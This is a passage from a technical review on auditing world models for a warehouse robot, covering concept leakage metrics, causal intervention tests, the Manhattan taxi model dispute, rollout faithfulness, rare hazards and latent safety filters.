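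These models exhibit concept leakage, meaning that a learned concept carries information beyond what its name covers. Suppose the robot must also stop for wet floors, but "wet floor" isn't one of the concepts. The network may learn to return 0.1 for "occupied" in a clear, dry aisle and 0.4 in a clear, wet one. Both round to "clear", so the concept's accuracy doesn't drop, and the final layer can use the difference to make the robot stop for the water. If a supervisor corrects the 0.4 to 0, the robot drives onto the wet floor. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a concept "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team, because the name helps predict that a person is male.

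Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with mutual information. If c is the true value of a concept, ĉ the predicted value and y the label, the concepts-task leakage is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

averaged over the concepts. It is positive when a prediction carries more information about the label than the true concept does. A companion score, interconcept leakage (ICL), makes a similar comparison between pairs of concepts.

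They compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy on both concepts and labels. For one pair, which classified rendered shapes, they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. One model's accuracy didn't drop, while the other's fell 67 percentage points below what the true concepts allowed. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older impurity score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. That score was also well above zero for models that round each concept to 0 or 1, which prevents leakage.

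However, a model can have a low leakage score because it bypasses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design had a CTL of 0.002, against 0.05 to 0.11 for three others, only because it predicted the label directly from the image. Leakage estimates also depend on the method. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the choice of classifier affected how stable their own leakage measure was.

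Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always bad. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that leakage makes models harder to interpret and correct. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. On a task of identifying bird species from only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed latents was right 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a model without leakage, and predicted the concepts about equally well. It also improved when people corrected its concepts, because it had been trained with a penalty for predicting the wrong label when given the true concepts.

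Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies information the named concepts lack and each concept's own information stays in a known part of the latent. This suits a world model, which needs thousands of unnamed latents to predict anything and can keep them as long as g doesn't use them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a network exploiting accidental correlations is a legitimate concern, but the argument doesn't address it. This is the main concern for the warehouse, because an "occupied" reading that depends partly on high-visibility vests could score well on all the usual measures.

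### Choosing a score

The right score depends on the question. All the scores below use latents from real frames, so none tests whether the latents predicted during a rollout still encode the concept.

| Audit question | Score to report | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a simple probe read a continuous quantity, such as a worker's distance? | R² on unseen episodes, separately for each quantity | Errors close to the safety threshold |
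| Does a single latent carry the quantity? | MCC for that pair, or completeness | A random encoder, and correlations between the true factors |
| Does that latent carry anything else? | DCI-D or T-MEX | Informativeness, and whether the sample is large enough for the tests |
| Has the model lost a factor? | R² or informativeness for each factor | Whether other factors determine the missing one |
| Does the reading of "occupied" depend on lighting or clothing? | The conditional independence test from T-MEX | The size of any dependence, and cases that separate the two |
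| Does a named concept carry hidden information about the decision? | CTL and ICL | The effect of substituting the true concept values |
| Will the robot miss a person? | Miss rate and false alarm rate at the robot's own threshold | The number of separate encounters, and how many the robot missed entirely |

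## Testing whether the model uses the concept and carries it forward in time

Scores on real frames do not test two of the five claims about having a concept. Claim 4 is that rollouts carry the concept forward, and Claim 5 is that the model's predictions depend on it. To test Claim 5, an auditor changes the latent and checks whether the predictions change as the concept implies they should.

### Concepts that a model stores but doesn't use

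A network can hold information that doesn't affect its output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports an example from a network that estimates the direction neutrinos came from. One latent marked bright, clean events. Setting it to zero changed the error in the estimated direction by 0.034°, little more than the 0.024° from zeroing unrelated latents that were active about as often.

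To run such a test, let v be a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction among the latents. If the latents average zero, the auditor can remove the concept with

z′ = z − (v·z)v

or add it with

z′ = z + αv,

where α sets the strength. If the warehouse model uses this direction, removing it from the latent of an occupied frame should make the person disappear from the predicted future, while the shelves stay where they are. The control is an edit of the same size in a random direction, because any large change to the latent can disrupt a prediction.

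A linear probe's weights can be the wrong direction for v. Suppose z₁ = c + l and z₂ = l, where c encodes a person's presence and l the lighting. A probe can read c exactly as z₁ − z₂, but when a person steps in, only z₁ changes. To raise c by 1 along the probe's weights, the auditor would add 0.5 to z₁ and subtract 0.5 from z₂, which also dims the lighting by 0.5. Subtracting the average latent of frames without a person from that of frames with one gives the right direction if the average lighting is the same in both groups.

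### Causal abstraction in a worked case

Causal abstraction makes this kind of test systematic. The auditor writes a small causal model in human terms, then checks whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the small model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory.

For the warehouse, the small model could have one rule: the bump sensor fires if the path is occupied and the robot drives forward. The hypothesis is that the world model stores "occupied" along v. The auditor takes a base frame with a clear aisle and a source frame with a worker in the path, and copies only the component along v from one latent to the other:

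z′ = z_base + (v·z_source − v·z_base)v.

The auditor then runs the latent dynamics from z′ with the command "drive forward". The bump sensor should now fire according to the small model's rule. If the world model also predicts that it fires, the two models agree on this swap. If v encodes the aisle lights instead, the world model will predict a brighter aisle and no bump.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two models agree. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure faithfulness. If the accuracy is 100%, the small model is an exact abstraction of the network, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) puts it. If the accuracy is lower, the abstraction is approximate.

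The score depends on which pairs the auditor picks. Suppose base and source differ in "occupied" in 50 of 100 swaps, and v has no effect on the predicted bump. The prediction still matches the rule in the other 50 swaps, where nothing should change, so the overall score is 50% even though v has no effect. The auditor should report the score on the pairs that differ, which is 0%.

### When edits fail on a readable state

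Brodjian and colleagues, whose Othello probes came up earlier, used simulators of their test worlds to check every edit. They changed the simulator's state, made the corresponding edit to the latent, and compared the network's next prediction with the simulator's. Their edit index is −1 if the prediction still matches the unedited world and +1 if it matches the edited one. They tried steering along a linear probe, steering along a small nonlinear probe, and overwriting the latent with the output of an inverse map, a network trained to produce latents from simulator states.

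| World | Linear probe's skill (1 is perfect) | Linear steering | Nonlinear steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello without flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, two moving discs seen along 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |

In the second row, the probe is perfect but no edit works. In that version of Othello, pieces never change colour and every game fills the same checkerboard, so the square alone determines the colour. A probe reads the colours perfectly even from an untrained network, and prediction never requires the network to represent colour separately from the square. The same could happen in a warehouse. If there were always people in the loading bay and never anywhere else, a probe could read "person" from the location, but no edit would put a person in an aisle.

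Steering along a probe's direction failed in Rayworld, but the inverse map could still move a disc, so a failed edit of this kind doesn't prove that the model has no usable state. Brodjian and colleagues suspect that the network builds the next frame directly from recent ones, without an intermediate record of where the discs are. Steering improved when they trained it to render each frame from a viewpoint revealed only after it had computed the latent. In a version with eight rays, the edit index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for the linear probe and from −0.07 to +0.42 for the nonlinear one. A camera on a robot that turns unpredictably might help for the same reason.

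These edits were tested over only one step. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) edited a recurrent world model once and then let it run for 12 steps without new observations. The world contained two colliding objects, and the model had 192 latents. An edit confined to four directions was enough to change one component of an object's velocity and make the model follow the trajectory that the simulator gave for the changed velocity. The effect soon spread through the other latents, so the four directions are enough to introduce the change but don't contain all of the state that carries it forward.

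Edits to an object's position failed the specificity controls. This is a problem for the warehouse, where "occupied" depends mostly on position. The training data also included trajectories with sudden velocity changes, which ordinary footage would not contain.

### Steering VideoMAE with a concept vector

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) applied the adding test to the concept of physical impossibility in the video encoder VideoMAE. Alam used 360 labelled IntPhys clips and set aside 72 for testing. Half of the 360 clips showed an impossible event, such as one object passing through another. Of the linear probes on the 12 layers, the one at layer 5 was the most accurate (70.1%), but the one at layer 0 was nearly as accurate (69.8%).

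Alam used the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, as the concept activation vector v, added αv to every patch at layer 5, and read the result with the layer-5 probe. At α = 5, the probe's probability of "impossible" rose to 1.0 for the test clips, and at α = −5 it fell to about 0. The positive edit changed the classification of 25% of clips and the negative edit changed 75%, because the probe had classified about 75% as impossible before the edits. With α = 10, adding the vector at any layer from 0 to 5 changed 25% of classifications, while adding it at any layer from 6 to 11 changed none. Alam concludes that the physics representation is localized at layer 5 and earlier, and that physical reasoning in VideoMAE is "directly steerable."

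The evidence does not support a claim that strong. The probe computes w·z + b, where z is the average over patches, and v is w divided by its length. Adding αv to every patch therefore raises the probe's output by exactly α‖w‖, whatever the network does with the information. A probe trained on random labels would respond the same way. The cut-off after layer 5 also follows from the design, because a change at layer 6 cannot affect a reading taken at layer 5.

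The edits at layers 0 to 4 are a little more informative because they passed through further layers before reaching the probe, but no one examined a prediction. In their steering experiment on motion, Joseph and colleagues at least measured the effect with a separate probe. One could test Claim 5 by decoding the edited latents and checking whether the reconstructed patches now show an impossible event. Alam proposes this as future work.

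### The Manhattan taxi dispute

A disagreement over one taxi model shows how much the choice of method matters. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was a list of symbols for the origin, the destination and then the turns, such as "north" or "southwest". The training data did not include the map itself. The disagreement is about the largest model trained on random walks, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 91 million routes.

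This model passed the usual checks. Nearly all its top predictions for the next turn were legal, and a linear probe read the current intersection with 99% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues argue that checking one move at a time is too easy a test. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns of 1,000 rows each, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

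They looked instead at longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same onward routes, and the model met this standard only about half the time. Next they had it generate routes between 6,400 pairs of places and drew the map those routes implied. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they replaced the model's proposed turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest 75% of the time, only 51% of routes remained valid. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the street map.

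Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the latents of the same model. For each intersection, they averaged the latents of all rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. At layer 18, these directions let them identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

They then tested whether the model uses these directions. When the taxi was one move from its goal, they subtracted the direction for its real intersection and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move from the goal but required a different turn. The model chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections and 0% without an edit. Using probe weights as v worked in at most 59% of cases, so the choice of v matters in practice.

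The model also represents streets. When the team inserted an intersection and fed in a move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. A separate two-dimensional plane encodes the bearing of the goal. Removing it cut the share of distant goals reached from 94% to 23%, yet 99.5% of moves stayed legal, and removing a random plane changed nothing. This is a good intervention result because the edit impairs the model's ability to reach distant goals but leaves its ability to make legal moves nearly intact.

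The failures occur because the model packs 4,516 intersection directions into a space where 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variance, so the directions overlap (superposition). When the signal for the true intersection weakens and noise grows, the direction for a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but illegal at the taxi's actual position. Most of these mix-ups do not cause an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions.

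Serious errors cluster in states where the ride is already long but still far from the goal. Such states made up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the map-drawing test, but accounted for 57.4% of that test's illegal outcomes. Strengthening the correct direction after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

Vafa and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the model had a good map but made errors in using it. They added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, and the resulting map looked much better than the model's. But this control rules out only randomly scattered errors, and the model's errors are concentrated in one kind of ride. Their method could show that the model fails and under what conditions, but it couldn't distinguish a bad map from a good map used badly. Beckmann and colleagues could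 distinguish the two because they knew the true position at every step and could edit the network. In the models trained on shortest paths, the internal map was also bad, with fewer than a fifth of intersections reaching the 90% standard.

Beckmann and colleagues have the better evidence on whether the random-walk model contains a map. But a safety proof needs the model's answers to be correct, and an accurate map doesn't ensure that on a ride where the model loses track of its position. Their repair also required someone to supply the correct position, which a deployed robot wouldn't have.

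### When a world model is faithful

The taxi model had to track its position through a list of moves. A world model that plans has a harder task because it receives no observations during a rollout. The theorems on controlled dynamics give conditions under which training can recover the right dynamics. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) measured whether training does recover them.

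Let T be the real transition, so that action a takes state s to T(s, a), and let r(s) be the latent that the encoder produces when the world is in state s. With latent dynamics f, they call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Matching dynamics:** f(r(s), a) = r(T(s, a)) for every state and action. Predicting in the latent space gives the same result as acting in the world and encoding what follows.
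- **Sufficient state:** r never gives two different states the same latent.

A safety proof needs less than faithfulness, because the predicted latent only has to be correct about "occupied" and need not retain details such as the colour of the pallets. Faithfulness would be enough for any requirement about the state, if somebody could find the right g.

Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures the first condition. The auditor starts a rollout at the beginning of each recorded episode e, feeds in the recorded actions, and after H steps compares the predicted latent ẑ with the latent z that the encoder computes from the real observations. The paper averages R² over the latents, weighting each by its variance, which comes to

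LRC(H) = 1 − Σₑ ‖zₑ − ẑₑ‖² / Σₑ ‖zₑ − z̄‖²,

where z̄ is the average latent at step H. A perfect model scores 1, or 100%, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. An encoder that discards most of the state can also score well, since its latents are easy to predict, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train probes for the physical state alongside. Like other averages, LRC can also hide a rare hazard: if "occupied" accounted for 0.1% of the variance in the latents, losing it completely would cost a model only 0.1 percentage points.

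### High reward with poor rollouts

They tested three models: DreamerV3, which reconstructs its observations; TD-MPC2, which learns latents for predicting rewards and values; and LeWM, a joint-embedding model that learns without rewards. The tasks were deliberately simple. In Pendulum, a motor swings a pole upright. In CartPole, a cart moves from side to side to swing a pole upright. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm touches a target. They trained each model from camera images and, separately, from the true physical state, with four random seeds. The test data were 1,000 episodes of largely random actions per task.

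Models could earn high rewards despite poor rollouts. In CartPole, a TD-MPC2 model that received one image plus the true velocities earned a reward of 865, almost as much as the 878 earned by the model trained on the true state. But after 30 steps, the first model's LRC was 5%, while the second's was 83%. The first model's learned controller may compensate for its bad predictions. Good rollouts weren't sufficient for high rewards either. A version of LeWM with an LRC of 94% at 30 steps earned only 195, because swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps.

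The probes showed that part of the problem was velocity. Each probe's error was measured as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. It was 0–7% for positions in most conditions and 3–22% for velocities, where models trained on images did clearly worse than those trained on the true state. A single image shows where things are but not how fast they move. In CartPole, the rollouts of all three image-trained models diverged from the real path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

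In the warehouse, a worker's velocity determines whether a path that is clear now will be occupied when the robot gets there. If the model's estimate of the worker's walking speed is off by half a metre per second, its predicted position for the worker will be off by a metre after two seconds, which is twice the margin on either side of the strip.

Giving the models the true velocities at the start of a rollout raised TD-MPC2's LRC at ten steps from 30% to 81%, but didn't help DreamerV3. Missing velocity also doesn't explain everything. Another test scrambled the full physical state of CartPole with layers of invertible transformations, which preserve all the information. LeWM solved the task with no scrambling or one layer, but failed with two or three.

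Their noise experiment gives the clearest reason to test rollouts separately. Instead of a learned model, the planner used the CartPole simulator, with the true state as its latents. When they added noise to each predicted transition, LRC and reward fell together, but probes kept a perfect R² of 1 at every noise level because the encoding was unchanged. Testing probes only on real frames would therefore have missed badly wrong predictions. When they instead scrambled the state and added noise to the encoder, leaving the transitions exact, LRC collapsed although decoding stayed good and reward could stay high.

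These are small deterministic worlds, and the paper presents the failures as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model. For a given concept, the auditor can test Claim 4 directly by running g on the predicted latents and recording the miss rate at each number of steps ahead, up to the time the robot needs to stop.

### Reading prediction error as surprise

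*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tests whether an auditor can do without g and treat a large prediction error as a sign that something physically unexpected has happened. It uses rendered clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In both settings, some clips show the ball stopping at platform height, which is possible only on the platform, and others show it falling further, which is possible only through the gap.

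V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, both over the gap and on the platform. Over the gap, stopping was the impossible event, so the impossible event had the larger error, as it should. On the platform, the impossible event was the ball passing through a solid surface, and it had a smaller error than the ordinary event. The error therefore tracked whether the ball stopped rather than whether the event was possible. When a single fixed error threshold was used to flag impossible events, it was right 53.9% of the time, with possible and impossible events weighted equally, and it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible ones.

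The paper proposes six checks to run before anyone calls an error "surprise". The checks were run on several models, so no single model has a result in every row.

| Check | What they found |
|---|---|
| A probe can tell possible from impossible events in new scenes | 57.9% accuracy for V-JEPA 2, where chance is 50% |
| Changes of appearance move the latents little, and in different directions from physical changes | A change of hue moved V-JEPA 2's final latents by 8% of the typical distance between videos, with a small overlap in direction |
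| Wrong actions raise the error when the outcome stays the same | Yes, in all three action-conditioned models |
| Appearance and frozen frames don't drive the error | Failed: repeating one frame raised it, and recolouring a whole clip lowered it |
| Impossible events have a larger error in every setting | Failed on the solid platform |
| A threshold set on some scenes works on others | Failed, with frequent false alarms |

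They regard the last two checks as decisive for any practical use. A model can pass the first three and still be useless as an alarm. The checks also don't cover a difficulty in warehouses, where the main hazard breaks no physical law and a worker standing still in the robot's path is among the easiest things in the building to predict.

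## Dangerous states that are rare in the training data

Only one frame in 5,000 of the warehouse footage shows a person in the robot's path. The model can lose a hazard this rare if the encoder leaves the person out of the latent or a rollout turns an occupied aisle into an empty one. Sometimes the sensors never recorded the hazard. The auditor has to find out which of these happened, because each needs a different remedy.

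### When training drops a rare hazard

A short calculation illustrates how rarity affects what an encoder keeps, but the sizes are invented and real encoders are neither linear nor perfectly trained.

Suppose a linear encoder has a fixed number of latents and learns to reconstruct each frame with the least squared error. *Autoencoder Node Saliency* (2017) notes that such a network is similar to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Let p now be the share of frames that contain the hazard, and let a be the size of the change it makes to a frame. The variance due to the hazard is

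a²p(1 − p).

For a = 10 and p = 0.0002, this is 0.02. An irrelevant flicker in the lighting, which changes every frame slightly, could easily have a variance of 1. Leaving out the hazard adds 0.02 to the average error, compared with 1 for the flicker, so an encoder with one latent to spare will use it for the flicker. The hazard would have to appear in about one frame in 100 for its omission to add as much error.

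Other models have latents to spare but pay a penalty for the information they store. Let the penalty be β for each nat, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. For a rare hazard, recording whether it is present takes about p(ln(1/p) + 1) nats per frame on average. If the record reduces the reconstruction loss by S nats in each hazard frame, the average saving is pS. Keeping the hazard is therefore worthwhile if

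S > β(ln(1/p) + 1).

The threshold for the warehouse is 9.5β. If the hazard were 100 times rarer, the threshold would rise only to 14.1β, because rarity reduces the penalty for recording the hazard almost as much as it reduces the benefit. The latent variables can therefore still record a hazard that is rare.

Visual size makes a bigger difference. If the loss is half the squared error, encoding a hazard with a = 10 saves 50 nats per hazard frame, far more than the threshold when β = 1. A person's area in the image shrinks with the square of the distance, and so does a². At about 2.3 times the distance, the saving falls to 9.5 nats, and beyond that distance even the best encoder would leave the person out.

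A small experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) also separates rarity from importance. A network was trained to compress 32 features into eight latents. The features were equally rare, each absent 95% of the time, but errors on some counted more than errors on others. The trained network represented 22 features well and completely dropped the ten least important, which had less than about a tenth of the weight of the most important one.

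Both calculations also assume that training finds the best possible encoder. With only 200 occupied frames from a few encounters, a network can reduce its loss by memorizing those encounters, which won't help with a new visitor. Narrow footage can make even common variables harder to recover, as LeJEPA's results on goal-directed data showed.

Reconstruction has one advantage for rare hazards. *TaskSense* (2026) criticizes it for making latents preserve visual content whether or not that content matters for control, but this also gives the latents some chance of representing a person when people rarely affect the task. *Segment to Focus* (2026) removes distractions by computing the loss only inside a mask around the agent, so the predictions show the agent sharply and everything outside the mask as a blurred texture. If a warehouse team used such a mask and forgot to include people, the predictions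 would blur them too. Slots don't automatically solve the problem, since Wang and colleagues list rare objects among the things that object-centric models may miss.

### Driving models that leave out the crash

Driving data have the same imbalance. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports that SHRP2, a large study of everyday driving, recorded only hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes. Because drivers usually escape, footage of a dangerous moment nearly always ends safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests whether models trained on such footage can predict a crash at all.

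The test used 100 dashcam scenes in which the car carrying the camera ended up in a collision. Each model received one frame from shortly before the crash and the path the car then took, and generated a video of what would follow. When the frame came from half a second before impact, two existing driving models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes. A new model, trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, generated one in 86%.

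When Vista and GEM avoided a collision, the car most often left the path the researchers had specified, for example by stopping early. In other videos, the gap to the other vehicle never closed, or the other vehicle vanished. Probing only the real frame might not reveal this fault, because the other vehicle could be present in the first latent and disappear during the rollout.

The new model generated false collisions slightly more often, in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the same accident collection, compared with 2% for the older models. No model generated a collision in more than 1% of 100 routine driving clips from another dataset. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the accident videos, because the new model's training loss also gave extra weight to the parts of the image containing other road users. In a separate test, that loss made generated road users follow prescribed paths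 more closely, especially pedestrians, who cover few pixels.

Better predictions of crashes led to better choices. In each of 200 test scenes, two driving programs proposed different paths, only one of which succeeded. Choosing between the paths with Vista's videos gave a driving score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 with the new model's and 0.959 for a perfect choice. The researchers also pulled a pedestrian dummy across the path of a real van. Once the dummy had started to cross, Vista's videos favoured braking in 30% of the frames tested, while the new model's videos favoured it in all of them. But the new model needs about 23 seconds to generate 25 frames, so it cannot yet steer a moving vehicle.

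### Latent safety filters

A latent safety filter monitors a world model's latent state and replaces any action it classifies as unsafe. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents one for failures that are easy to recognize but hard to define in equations, such as spilling a bag of sweets.

They first train a classifier ℓ on labelled examples, so that ℓ(z) is negative when the latent shows a failure and positive otherwise. They then define a value V that looks ahead:

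V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a))}.

Suppose the robot is a metre from a worker and ℓ(z) = 0.5, since nothing has happened yet. If the robot would hit the worker even under full braking, and ℓ would be −0.2 at the collision, then V(z) is −0.2. A negative V means that the model predicts failure whatever the robot does, even if the failure is still some way off. The filter allows the planned action if V of the predicted next latent is high enough. Otherwise it substitutes the action that leads to the highest V. A learning program estimates V from rollouts, so this doesn't require more real accidents.

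The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a base controller trained by imitation. Nakamura and colleagues state that any assurance holds only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

### Hazards that the sensors don't show

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* distinguishes two ways in which missing sensor information can make a filter fail. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the robot is violating a constraint now, as when an ordinary camera films an overheating motor. In a prediction gap, the failure is visible once it happens, but the model can't reliably predict it from the observations, for example when a worker is about to step out from behind a shelf.

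The team created each gap on a real robot arm. For the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. They trained a Dreamer model on 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan by remote control. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both a colour and a thermal camera, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials when it had only the colour camera.

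In the prediction-gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The training data were 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle. A colour camera shows a spill clearly, but before a spill, only a touch sensor on the gripper gives evidence of whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model assigned a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused spills, while the model with touch did so only once.

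In a simulated version of the hotplate task, a filter trained on colour images learned the wrong behaviour. The vehicle heated up while it was on a hot area, but the colour image showed it as burnt only after it had left. So the filter kept the vehicle on the hot area, where it overheated without the damage ever becoming visible. A filter trained on thermal images drove the vehicle away in time.

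The paper proposes a diagnostic for each gap. For estimation gaps, the auditor trains a linear probe to predict the safety label from the encoded observation, then estimates the fraction of the uncertainty about the label that the observation removes. This fraction is I(Y; X)/H(Y), where Y is the label and X is the observation. It is 0 if the observation gives no information about the label and 1 if it determines the label. The table also shows balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight.

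| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.22 | 87% | 63% |
| Wax, thermal camera | 0.80 | 97% | 98% |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.96 | 99% | 99% |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.22 | 84% | 69% |

An accuracy of 87% would hide the estimation gap in the first row. The third row shows that the diagnostic cannot detect a prediction gap, since the colour camera recognizes spilled rice almost perfectly.

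To find prediction gaps, the auditor runs the model for 16 steps without new observations and compares the predicted safety labels with the real ones. Averages hide the problem here too. The two rice models had almost identical overall scores, but when their predictions disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time and the colour-only model about 25%.

Adding the missing sensor is the obvious remedy, but the team also found ways to manage with the colour camera alone. For the wax, they trained a model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the thermal images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that latents encoded stiffness only if the model had to predict touch readings. The colour images still contained little information about the temperature, so the filter lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at more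 variable temperatures.

For the rice, they set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses past cases to choose a threshold with a known error rate on similar future ones. They used 50 recorded spills and aimed to miss about 12% of dangerous movements. The colour-only robot then had to stop whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2%, while the robot with touch could wait until 24%. Calibration made the two equally safe, with each spilling rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle, but it made the colour-only robot much less useful. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, that robot completed the movement in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the robot with touch. The method also required 50 real spills, so a warehouse could not use it to prevent collisions with people, because it could not collect 50 real collisions.

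### Recognizing unfamiliar situations

If nobody can list every hazard in advance, a filter could treat any situation unlike the training data as dangerous. Identifying such situations is called out-of-distribution detection. However, a model may represent an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one before the detector processes it.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes an encoder that, given an unseen maze, could put the agent and the goal in the right places but reconstruct the walls of a maze from training. In a warehouse, the equivalent would be a model that encodes an aisle with an unusual obstacle as an ordinary empty aisle.

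When a dangerous state is missing from the training data, a world model's rollouts can predict a safe one instead. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data contained no examples of a car entering a certain forbidden region. When a planned path led into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The resulting latent looked normal, so checking it alone would not reveal the error.

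Seo and colleagues therefore check the transition instead. They train several networks to predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. The networks should agree where there was plenty of training data and disagree where there was little. If u measures their disagreement and ε is the highest acceptable value, the filter replaces ℓ with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. Excessive disagreement then counts as a failure, and the filter steers away from actions that lead to it. In a simulated driving task, this approach had a balanced accuracy of 94% in separating safe states from unsafe ones. A method that judged only how unusual the latent was had 77%.

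They also tested 1,000 attempts by a simulated arm to pull the middle block out of a stack without toppling the top one.

| Filter | Failures | Unfinished attempts | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter that also avoids uncertainty | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The new filter prevented a third of the remaining failures but intervened about five times as often. Examples of failure still mattered, since a version trained only on successful attempts failed 28% of the time. Seo and colleagues choose ε by conformal prediction on ordinary recordings, which limits how often the filter raises an alarm in familiar situations. This does not limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar situation, and such a miss could injure someone.

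Disagreement can also fade during a long rollout. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started Dreamer-type models in unfamiliar states on four simulated tasks. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. They attribute this to rollouts drifting towards familiar regions of the latent space. A rollout that starts with a person in an unusual posture could drift towards predicting an ordinary empty aisle, with all the networks in agreement.

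Hansen and Wang had more success with three other warning signals. One measures how much a predicted latent changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. Each signal had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with the error of 24-frame predictions. However, the test sequences came from tasks the model had trained on, so the result doesn't show that the signals would catch a new kind of hazard. The model's architecture also differed from the one Berger and colleagues studied.

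*MEND* (2026) looks for errors in individual patches of the scene, because errors become more concentrated in patches as they grow. This should help when a person is small in the frame and their patches barely affect an average over the whole frame. The method can also move suspicious patches back towards valid latents. That could be dangerous when the hazard is rare, because the nearest familiar patch to an unusual person may be bare floor. The method's other option, saving the flagged predictions for retraining, is safer for the warehouse.

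### Adjusting to observed errors

A robot can also compare its model's predictions with what happens next. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show why this helps. In their simulation, a car entered a slippery region and travelled 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. The networks in the uncertainty-aware filter kept agreeing because they had all learned the normal speed, so the filter didn't react and the car hit an obstacle.

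Cao and Bansal's filter measures the distance between each predicted latent and the latent the encoder computes from the next observation. It uses recent errors to choose a radius around the next prediction, then acts on the lowest V it can find within that radius. Larger errors make the filter more cautious. In the slippery region, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter turned the car away in time.

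They also made 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the observations arrived late, the best of the other filters rescued half as many failing throws as theirs did. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, the uncertainty-aware filter had the fewest failures but often stalled before finishing the task.

Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the limit is loose. With the settings from the simulated arm, the error could exceed the radius in up to 47% of steps in a 100-step run, with 95% confidence. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts changing the robot's actions. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and provides no formal guarantee of safety. If a person steps out a metre ahead of the robot, the first large error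 may come too late. If the encoder drops people altogether, the predicted and observed latents can match perfectly even when someone is in the robot's path.

### Adding hazards to the training data

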